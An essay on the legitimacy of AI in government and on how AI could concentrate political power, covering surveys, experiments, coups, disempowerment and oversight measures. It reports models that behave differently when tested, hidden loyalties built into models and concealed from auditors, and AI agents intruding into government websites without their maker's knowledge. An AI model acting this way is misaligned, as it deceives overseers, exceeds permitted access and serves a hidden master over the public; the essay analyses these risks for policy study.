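Two papers from 2026 discuss what would make automated administration rightful as well as lawful. Abiri proposes three principles. One of them, integration, means that the rules an AI applies should come from institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them. For the travel allowance, parliament or the minister would have to decide what counts as walking distance for a sick person, instead of letting the supplier settle it in an instruction to the model. The agency would also publish every change. Otherwise it could change its policy through a software update and avoid the public comment that a new rule would need, a danger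 Abiri takes from Calo and Citron.

Familiarity means giving reasons in a form that the people affected already know how to use. A patient would get a short letter in plain language that names the rule and the facts behind the refusal. Contestation means an impartial review, within a published time limit, that can correct the rule as well as the individual result. Robodebt lacked such a review. If each tribunal ruling had forced the government to re-examine every debt calculated the same way, the scheme might have ended in 2017.

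Abiri's proposal has a gap because it is mainly concerned with perceived legitimacy. A government can make a system look familiar without making it answerable. Diella, for example, was given a folk costume when nobody outside the government knew how the system worked. Abiri's demand for real review partly guards against this, but an agency short of money could easily adopt the friendly letters and skimp on the reviewers, who cost far more.

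Rost tests AI governance against six requirements, which include legitimacy, accountability and people's practical ability to contest decisions that affect them. The remedy for an opaque system depends on why it is opaque. The method behind COMPAS is a trade secret, so a law that forced disclosure would solve most of the problem. Publishing the code would not solve the problem with some recent language models, which can detect when somebody is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Because a system may behave differently in a test, the travel agency, which approved its software after an acceptance test, would need to keep checking random samples of real decisions once the system is in use.

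### The case for automated administration

Human administration is often much worse than its defenders think. In a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of being granted asylum by one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building. Few people would attribute a gap that large to individual attention to each case. An AI that applied one published standard to everybody would at least treat similar applicants alike.

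AI can also be easier to audit than an official. An auditor can rerun all 12,000 travel claims with only the patient's nationality changed and count how many results differ. This test wouldn't work on a human official, who would remember the first round and may not know the real reasons for a decision. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its journalists could measure this because every defendant had a score on file, whereas a judge's private hunches are not recorded.

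A system that applies a rule consistently will also repeat any error in it. Robodebt repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. But because the mistake was the same each time, the government could identify the people it had wronged and refund them without reopening every case from scratch. Those people would have been much harder to find if a thousand careless officials had made the errors instead.

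Language models somewhat weaken the argument that AI makes decisions more consistent and easier to audit. They can give different answers to two claims that say the same thing in different words, and a supplier can replace one version with another overnight. An agency therefore has to test for consistency, and to allow audits it has to keep the old version of the model as well as the paperwork. Rigid consistency also has drawbacks. An official who meets a patient in distress can sometimes see that the rule doesn't fit, and officials can check those above them by refusing improper orders.

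The agency can treat approvals and refusals differently. Suppose 9,000 of the 12,000 claims look valid. The AI could pay those immediately, and the three officials could decide the other 3,000, with nine minutes for each. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, which the agency could estimate by checking a sample. In return, most patients would get their allowance the same day, and an official would have time to read the doctor's letter before refusing any claim.

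## Whether people accept AI in political decisions

A patient may be glad that an AI approved a travel allowance within the hour but still object to an AI closing a bus route. Researchers measure such reactions as perceived legitimacy, which is how far people believe that a decision-maker has the right to decide. The share of people who favour giving political decisions to AI has ranged from under 4 per cent to 75 per cent, depending on the question and the country.

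### A majority for algorithms in parliament

The highest figures for support come from May 2021, 18 months before the release of ChatGPT. For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, researchers asked people how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that would use their personal data "to maximise your interests". In Europe 51 per cent were in favour, compared with 75 per cent in China and 40 per cent in the United States. Within Europe, support ranged from 66 per cent in Spain to 31 per cent in Britain. Over 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, while most people over 55 did not.

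The European majority was thin, at 51 per cent. Only 16 per cent were strongly in favour, and the survey had no "don't know" option. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) reports a total sample of 2,769 people in 11 countries. With about 250 people per country, any one country's figure could easily be wrong by six points. The 51 per cent also appears to be a simple average of nine European countries, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population lowers it to about 50 per cent.

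The bigger problem is that the question combined several issues. Some people may have liked the idea of fewer politicians and cared little about what replaced them. In September 2020, about 70 per cent of Italian voters had backed cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600, with no AI involved. The question also described the algorithm as serving the respondent's own interests, which is hard to turn down. No parliament could do that for everyone, since the passengers on Route 4 and Route 9 want different things.

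In the same survey, people were much less keen on AI when the decision was about them personally. Only 30 per cent of Europeans would rather have an AI than a human decide on their welfare payments, and 33 per cent preferred an AI for a work visa, even though they had first been told that AI is often more accurate than people. In Spain, support was 66 per cent for algorithms in parliament but 41 per cent for welfare payments. The most likely explanation for this gap is that people compared AI with politicians in the first case and with an ordinary official in the second.

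Two years earlier, the university had asked Europeans whether they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. One in four said yes, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The change in wording could account for most of the difference between the 2019 and 2021 results, so support probably did not double.

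### Compared with whom?

Oscar Jonsson, the academic director of the centre that ran the survey, linked the 2021 result to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". Lechterman (2023), in *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI*, likewise reads the figures as a sign of dissatisfaction with existing institutions, but also of excitement about new technology. The survey gives some support to the link with dissatisfaction, since Europeans chose an end to corruption as the step that would most improve their belief in democracy.

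An American experiment suggests that people's opinion of the human alternative affects what they think of a machine. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) asked about traffic enforcement by police officers and by automated cameras. Black respondents were more favourable to the same cameras when they learned that the police force had few Black officers.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, has found a similar preference for AI over politicians in its Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in dozens of countries. In results quoted by CleanTechnica (2026), 58 per cent of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. (The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent for better decisions, but this looks like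 a confusion of the two questions, since the organisation's other pages give about 37.)

People who trust a chatbot more than a politician may still not trust it very much. That trust also does not extend to the companies that make chatbots. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36.9 per cent of participants distrusted AI companies, while only 15.5 per cent distrusted chatbots. Many Americans do not trust politicians to manage AI either. In the September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. This distrust is a problem for anyone who wants to use an AI because politicians are untrustworthy, since a company would have to build it and politicians would probably have to choose and supervise it.

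### Help wanted, rulers not

In a later round of the dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. An AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide was the choice of 49.7 per cent, and only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them. The participants do not represent the world's population, because the project recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67 per cent were under 35.

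This result, taken with the 37 per cent who think AI could decide better than their representatives, is close to Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss. If the two groups of participants were comparable, at least nine in ten of those who thought AI would decide better did not choose to be governed by it. Even when researchers told participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

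But only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them, which is roughly how every representative democracy works. People asked for their favourite arrangement will choose to have a say themselves, but this doesn't show that they would reject other arrangements or that they would attend meetings. When the alternative was a longer meeting in person, 33 per cent preferred an AI that quickly applied existing rules. In an earlier round, 28 per cent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

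Participants' support for AI in public discussion depended on what it would do. About 27 per cent would let an AI represent their arguments, but fewer than 10 per cent would send one to a meeting in their place. Only 13.5 per cent would base new policy on common ground identified by AI, which suggests that few would accept turning the Habermas Machine's statements directly into law. By contrast, about 77 per cent said they would be more likely to get involved if an AI report told them what a decision would mean for their own household.

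Americans gave similar answers in late 2026, when Blue Rose Research polled a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. One question asked about a blissful life without material worries, in which AI did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions. Koenfucius (2026) writes in *Rule by AI* that the question compared this to the life of well-cared-for "pet dogs", and that two thirds rejected it.

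The comparison to pets probably pushed some respondents towards rejection, because few people like to think of themselves that way. More might have accepted the same life if the question had described it as a comfortable early retirement. There is also some reason for caution about the pollster. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticised an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI because the survey's stated purpose was to find the messages that most increased support for the Democratic Party.

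Still, other pollsters have found the same general wariness. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with little difference between the parties. That question was about AI in general, though, and someone who wants AI under human control might still accept a council using it to plan bus routes.

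Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American opinion on AI to see how much the wording mattered. A middle option made a large difference. When the Pew Research Center offered one, 37 per cent took it, and only 9 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Wording can therefore change the size of a majority considerably without changing which side is larger. The IE question may have changed which side was larger, because it changed what people were comparing AI with.

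### Experiments that change the decision-maker

An experiment can separate what people think of AI from what they think of politicians more easily than a survey can, because it can describe the same decision to everyone and vary only who makes it. Starke and Lünich ran such an experiment in 2020 with 572 people. Each person read about one of three ways for the European Union to make decisions: by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by the two together.

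People saw politicians working alone as the most open to citizens' participation (input legitimacy). They rated politicians working with AI no differently from politicians working alone on the quality of the process (throughput legitimacy) and of the results (output legitimacy). They tended to see AI on its own as illegitimate. This fits the distinction between an AI that recommends and one that decides. But consulting an AI did not make politicians' decisions seem any better, so a government that hopes to win back public trust this way may be disappointed.

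People accept automated decisions in some settings. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) gave scenarios from health, justice and the media to 958 Dutch adults, who often rated specific decisions by an AI as highly as decisions by human experts, or higher. König notes that studies of simple administrative tasks have also found signs of acceptance. In these two experiments, AI compared less favourably with politicians than with doctors and judges, which is the opposite of what we would expect if attitudes to AI depended only on distrust of politicians. Perhaps people think that choosing a society's priorities is a different kind of job from judging a case, although the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

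When researchers measure perceived legitimacy, they may partly be measuring approval of the result. Marco Lünich and Kimon Kieslich (2022) asked 1,602 Germans about a decision, made by either people or an algorithm, to give either teachers or prisoners priority for Covid-19 vaccines. Participants thought the decision more legitimate when they wanted the prioritized group to have the vaccine, and this effect was about the same whether people or an algorithm had decided. Researchers who want to learn whether people accept a decision-maker therefore have to look at those who dislike the decision.

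### Getting the losers to agree

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of outvoted people to accept a result. If 52 per cent of residents want to keep Route 4 and 48 per cent want to keep Route 9, a council that keeps Route 4 needs nearly half the residents to accept a decision they opposed. Losers tend to accept a result if they think the procedure was fair, and it helps if they have a chance of winning next time. An AI that could never be replaced would take away that second reason.

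For *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues built a system meant to help people accept decisions that go against them. An AI interviews people aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and political views. A language model then predicts from the transcript how strongly each person would support a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. The predictions matched people's initial positions 82 per cent of the time. The system shows each person as a cartoon figure on a map, with opponents on the left and supporters on the right. Users can click on a figure to read about that person's experiences and hear extracts in the person's own voice. They have to look at three people with different views before seeing the result.

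In the experiment, 181 Americans recruited through Prolific voted on three proposals, including a $30-an-hour minimum wage. The researchers made sure that every participant lost every vote. About half had taken the AI interview and about half saw the map, in all four combinations, so the researchers could separate the two effects.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it came about by 0.77, which are large effects for an experiment of this kind. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, and the true effect could be close to zero. People's views on the policies hardly changed, so the map seems to have helped them accept a loss without persuading them that the other side was right.

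The interview made people feel more heard, but those who had taken it gained much less trust from the map. Their trust rose by an estimated 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for those who had not taken it. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they felt more invested and so reacted worse when the decision went against them. One participant who took the interview but did not see the map said, "When it went my way... they must have listened." A city that asks residents for a 45-minute interview may raise expectations that its decision then disappoints.

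The study can't show how people would react to a real loss, because nobody's wages depended on the result and participants answered straight after using the system. Participants were also told that a majority vote, not an AI, had made the decisions. The findings are therefore about using AI to explain a human vote to the people who lost it, which is a more modest role than most of the surveys covered.

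### Acceptance without a right, and a right without acceptance

Fulay and colleagues had to choose which people appeared on the map so that every participant would appear to have lost. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse, though no vote had actually gone against either group. Yet people who saw the map trusted the outcome more than people who did not. Some participants suspected that the percentages were invented, and one decided the system was genuine after hearing their own recording in it.

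This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but a government could do the same to its citizens. If the council wanted to close Route 9, it could show each patient a map full of sympathetic commuters with moving stories, all of them real, and hide that most residents disagreed. The patients might accept the closure calmly. Because their acceptance would depend on a false belief about what their neighbours wanted, it would not give the council a right it lacked.

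People can also reject an authority that has the right to decide. Few participants in the Global Dialogues wanted another person to make community decisions for them, but a fairly elected council keeps its authority even if residents would rather decide everything themselves. Similarly, suppose parliament authorised an agency to use an AI to approve travel allowances, with officials deciding refusals and hearing appeals. Most claimants might still dislike the AI and could vote for a party that promised to abolish it, but the agency would have the right to keep using it until that party won.

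On the democratic account of legitimacy, the 51 per cent in the IE survey therefore authorised nothing. They answered a hypothetical question without hearing arguments against the proposal, their answers had no consequences, and they could not change their minds later in a way that counted. Elected representatives can still take such a result as a reason to hold a proper debate, or widespread hostility as a reason to withdraw a system they are entitled to use. Acceptance matters more on the instrumental account, since a policy that people refuse to follow will produce poor results, but even there it is a means to good government, not proof of it.

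So far the evidence comes mostly from people asked to imagine an AI government or to imagine losing a vote. Surveys would be more useful if they tested whether people still accept AI after learning more about it. Researchers could tell people which company controls the AI, how often it makes mistakes and how voters could remove it, and then ask again. They could also follow up a year later with people who had been on the losing side of a real decision.

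## How AI can concentrate political power

Nobody can use much political power without other people's cooperation, which is one reason why one person rarely holds all of it. For example, a vote to remove an AI from a city's government only takes effect if officials count the ballots and switch the system off. If the mayor refuses to leave, the police must refuse to help the mayor stay. AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. It could also make many institutions depend on one company's advice, or gradually reduce citizens' influence without anyone deciding to do so.

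### Orders that people can refuse

States have always run on the labour of large numbers of people. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay for the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, points out that soldiers and police enforce a government's decisions, officials administer them, and taxpayers fund the whole apparatus. All of these people can withhold their help. AI could remove this check in four steps:

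1. A government gives AI some of the work that officials and soldiers used to do, often for good reasons such as cost or speed.
2. The people who remain find it harder to disobey, because AI monitors their work and could take it over.
3. The government gets more of its revenue from data centres and less from people's wages, so taxpayers have less to withhold.
4. A ruler who gives an unlawful order no longer has to persuade many people to carry it out.

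Suppose a president wants to ignore an election result and needs 1,000 people to help. If each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing publicly or warning somebody, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of helpers needed to 20, that chance rises to 82 per cent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, when in fact fear can keep a whole regiment quiet and one refusal can encourage others. But needing fewer helpers still reduces the number of people who could expose or obstruct the plot.

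Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials who work slowly, leak or refuse to cooperate have long protected democracy, and that autocrats could use AI surveillance to root them out. But officials can use the same tactics against a newly elected government. An official who delays a lawful bus closure because they preferred the other candidate isn't protecting anybody's rights. People's ability to refuse unlawful orders is the check worth keeping, though it may be hard to keep without tolerating some ordinary obstruction.

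### Loyalty or competence

Dictators tend to promote people for loyalty instead of talent, because a general who is good enough to win a war is also good enough to lead a coup. Their states govern badly as a result. Political scientists call this the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises a Foreign Affairs essay, co-written with the security expert Bruce Schneier, which argues that AI seems to offer dictators two ways to avoid this trade-off.

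AI can help rulers concentrate power by letting them monitor subordinates more closely. It can detect changes in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have their own interests. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records across over 150 official databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzling money or favouring relatives. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, apparently because it was too effective.

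Rulers can also concentrate power by replacing subordinates with AI altogether. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) opens with Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor who ran onto the set of a Russian evening news programme in March 2022 with a sign that said "Stop the war". Two years later Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were not real people. Replacing presenters with AI removes people who could make such a protest. The United Arab Emirates, which already has ambitious plans for AI in lawmaking, announced this year that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

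Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that replacing subordinates with AI would free a dictator from depending on people. Engineers still have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. They could hide a threat, delay an alert or make a camera network fail on the day a rival marches on the capital. Gunitsky and Schneier compare them to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which at first protected emperors but later auctioned the throne. The Russian government seems to know how much it needs such people, since it offered technology workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription when they began to leave in 2022.

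Most autocracies also can't build the best AI themselves. OpenAI and Oracle will run the UAE's data centre in Abu Dhabi, so part of the UAE's government will depend on American companies and law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the end of the month. If a government had replaced its officials with those models, the work those officials used to do would have suddenly stopped.

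Surveillance has limits even when it works as designed. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold, which trades false alarms against missed threats. Suppose 1,000 of a city's million residents are plotting against the regime. A sensitive system might flag 90 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else, or 900 plotters and 9,990 innocent people. A stricter one might flag only 999 innocent people but miss half the plotters. Arresting innocent people makes new enemies for the regime, but a stricter threshold leaves more plotters free. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how regimes, including China's, swing between the two approaches.

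A regime that has identified its opponents still needs people to arrest them, and Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* adds that people in China, the most digitally watched population in the world, still protest, although surveillance may prevent some protests. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that AI also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

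These are good reasons to doubt that AI has already made dictators secure, but they are weaker as predictions because nearly all of them assume the regime still needs people. If AI could maintain other AI, a ruler would need fewer engineers, and if robots could make arrests, the police could no longer hinder the ruler by refusing to make them. Gunitsky expects the need for engineers to last for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous.

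### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, examines what would happen if seizing power no longer required the support of many people. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military strategy, persuasion and hacking. With such AI, a very small group or even one person might be able to seize power in an established democracy. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try.

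Some AI might be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. If the head of state orders them to surround parliament, some may obey. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so a coup could succeed this way long before robots had replaced the whole army.

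Other AI systems might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. Human engineers are an obstacle today because they might notice and object. If AI did the engineering, a company's chief executive could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to later ones. Armies and ministries might eventually buy systems descended from a model corrupted years earlier. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims until they have a chance to act on them, though Forethought said in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

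A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and may never release those that are best at hacking or designing weapons. Delaying a release by a few months matters little if progress is slow, but it could give insiders an enormous advantage if AI were rapidly improving itself. Executives could then use the stronger AI to hide a model's loyalties from auditors who had only weaker tools.

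The argument that AI could enable coups concerns systems more capable than those of 2025, so there is no record of such coups from which to estimate their likelihood. Tools for detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems may improve as fast as the means of creating them. But the danger remains even if AI works as intended, because an AI that did exactly what its controller wanted would help a controller who wanted to stay in office after losing an election.

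### One adviser for a hundred agencies

A company can also gain power over many institutions without plotting to, by selling them all the same advice. Government is a growing market for AI. In an essay, Nathan Sanders and Schneier report that the White House budget office listed 3,611 current or planned uses of AI in federal agencies in April 2026, 70 per cent more than in the Biden administration's last list.

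Suppose 100 agencies each use an AI adviser, and any adviser has a 5 per cent chance of being biased, for instance towards contracts that benefit its maker. If the advisers are independent of one another, about five agencies will get biased advice. The chance that more than half will is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{100-k}\approx 4\times10^{-39}$$

which is zero for all practical purposes. If all 100 agencies use the same adviser, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them gets biased advice and a 5 per cent chance that all of them do. The average number is five in both cases, but only the shared adviser could plausibly mislead the whole government at once.

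| Independent suppliers, with equal shares of the agencies | Chance that at least one agency gets biased advice | Chance that most agencies do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | practically zero |

Sharing one AI adviser across a hundred government agencies can weaken the checks they place on one another. An audit office with a sound adviser may notice that the transport department's adviser keeps choosing the same contractor. If both offices use the same biased adviser, the auditor's AI may approve the contract too, and no agency's decisions will look odd beside the others'. Anyone who wanted to deliberately mislead most of the agencies would have to corrupt 51 independent advisers, but only one shared adviser. A shared adviser isn't always worse, however. One system is easier to inspect thoroughly than a hundred, and if each biased agency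 just wasted a million pounds, shared and independent advisers would cost the same on average.

According to the table, a government gets most of the protection from three to five suppliers, but only if their faults are independent. Five companies may have trained their models on the same web pages, or all built their products on a sixth company's model. If there is a 1 per cent chance that every supplier inherits the same bias, the chance of a biased majority can't fall below 1 per cent, however many suppliers the government uses. An agency that wants independent advice therefore needs to know which model each product uses, not just which company supplies it.

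### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their society without a coup or any single bad decision. States, economies and cultures serve people's interests partly because people can vote or choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI filled those roles more cheaply, that need would disappear, and institutions might gradually stop serving people even if nobody intended harm.

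Power could become concentrated gradually in the city with the two bus routes. The council replaces some of its staff with AI to save money. Neighbouring cities do the same and cut their taxes, so the council has to automate more to keep local businesses from moving. Those businesses replace their workers too, and the owner of a data centre becomes the city's largest taxpayer. Residents now have less money and get most of their news from AI, so they find it harder to organise a campaign or even follow what the council is doing. They still vote every four years, but no candidate can promise much that the data centre's owner would oppose. Each step is reasonable, and no one in the city ever suggests handing over control of it, which supporters of AI government openly propose.

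Ball similarly worries that people can lose power even if they keep voting for their representatives. Countries that live off oil are the usual comparison. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' work less than one that taxes wages, and in 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that relying on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that no longer needs taxpayers may be dangerous mainly where institutions are already weak.

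Retired people are another problem for the theory, because they do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live among soldiers, officials and workers who have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. A society that needed hardly anyone's labour would be a much harder test of whether votes are enough to keep politicians' attention.

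Another objection is that people would have very capable help from AI. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, residents could ask them whether the city is slipping out of their control and what to do about it. That would help with ignorance, but competition between cities would remain a problem. A council may know that it is automating too much and still be unable to stop while its neighbours carry on. If enough cities wanted a common limit, AI might help them negotiate one and check that everyone keeps to it.

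The theory is also hard to test, because almost any use of AI can look like a small step towards disempowerment. Governments could make it easier to test by tracking the share of their revenue that comes from wages, how often officials reverse an AI's recommendation, and whether an agency could still do its work if its AI were switched off for a week. By the first measure, people still have plenty of leverage, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of American federal revenue in 2024.

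### Rules for the models themselves

AI could replace people who might refuse to help someone seize power, so developers can try to make AI that refuses too. Anthropic's constitution, a 2026 document that describes how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help with one, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

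OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2025 version ruled out using OpenAI's models to erode participation in civic processes. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. This suits most requests, but it is harder to apply when the instructions come from a minister trying to escape a court's control, because the model has to decide how much the minister's intent should count.

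Rules that tell AI models to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs could make a real difference, since a plotter could lose the help of a million copies of a model at once. But a plotter can divide a plan into harmless-looking tasks or lie about their purpose. The company that wrote the rules can also rewrite them or train a special model without them. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general models but not every specialised one. A model trained on the rules might also have a hidden loyalty that takes priority over them.

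Forethought also asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis when two authorities disagree about the law. Suppose a president dismisses a minister, a court reinstates the minister, and both send instructions to the ministry's AI. If the AI obeys the president, it may be helping a coup. If it obeys the court, it has settled a dispute between branches of government, and if it does nothing, the ministry stops working. Thousands of human officials facing the same choice would decide separately and probably split, whereas copies of one model would probably all choose the same side. The company that trained the model could therefore end up deciding the crisis without even knowing about the dispute.

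### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can't tell from a published rule whether a company has trained its models to follow it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

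There is some evidence that outsiders notice what companies miss. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had got into the Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and that the company did not know until researchers at Transluce found the intrusions. Finding a carefully hidden loyalty would be much harder, especially for an assessor with weaker AI than the company it is checking.

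The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the power of AI assessors. An examiner works for a public authority that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't make the examiner leave. AI assessors have access because the companies agreed to it. METR assesses both companies, so if its methods miss a certain kind of hidden loyalty, they may miss it at both, which is the same concern raised by an adviser shared by many agencies. OpenAI's use of three other organisations reduces that risk.

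### A pledge at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of each company's board review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They also agreed to give a team the job of preventing unintended intrusions by AI (Görgen). According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

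Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* includes the remark "It's almost like a constitution". Constitutions usually give somebody the power to act when a ruler breaks them. Görgen points out that under this accord, no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. The reports go to the board of the audited company. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

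Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable, calling the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Companies can agree on a pledge faster than Congress can pass a law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month. That deadline will be an early test of whether a moral obligation is enough to make the companies act.

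The accord's more basic weakness as a check on concentrated power is that its signatories, heads of state and the leaders of AI companies, are among the people Forethought considers most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. They can restrain one another to some extent, but the accord gives no role to courts, legislators or voters, who would have to restrain them if they cooperated. The public can't easily judge the government's part either. In September a coalition organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing the most advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a government that reviews AI models must itself be open to public oversight.

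### Bills before Congress

A law could make the promises enforceable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which Congress has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

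A rule that applied only when a company released a model would do little about leaders who kept the most capable AI for themselves. Evaluators inside the companies would help more in that case, because they could see unreleased models. They would also have a right to be there, which METR's staff do not have.

The regulator might become a source of concentrated power. The Commerce Department answers to the president, who could have it block the models of a company that refused to cooperate and approve those of one that did. The order that shut off Anthropic's models in June shows how quickly the government can use its existing power over exports to take an AI away from everybody. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, letting companies appeal to a court, and giving the evaluators' reports to members of both parties. These safeguards would make it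 harder for a president to use the regulator privately, but they would also slow the regulator down in an emergency.

### Competition among models

If no company's AI were far ahead of the others, nobody could easily use AI to overpower everyone else. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers and avoid combining AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Ball wants a balance in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest, and compares it to the American founders' idea of setting ambition against ambition.

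Some people who worry about AI safety think that a few careful companies should get as far ahead as possible. The writer Scott Alexander has defended a version of this plan, in which those companies use their lead to pause and make their AI safe, then release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that anyone who believes they are the good side could use the same reasoning. An American company could use it to justify racing a Chinese one, and vice versa. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in this argument. He does identify the plan's weak point, which is that everyone else has to trust the leading company's belief that it is the good side.

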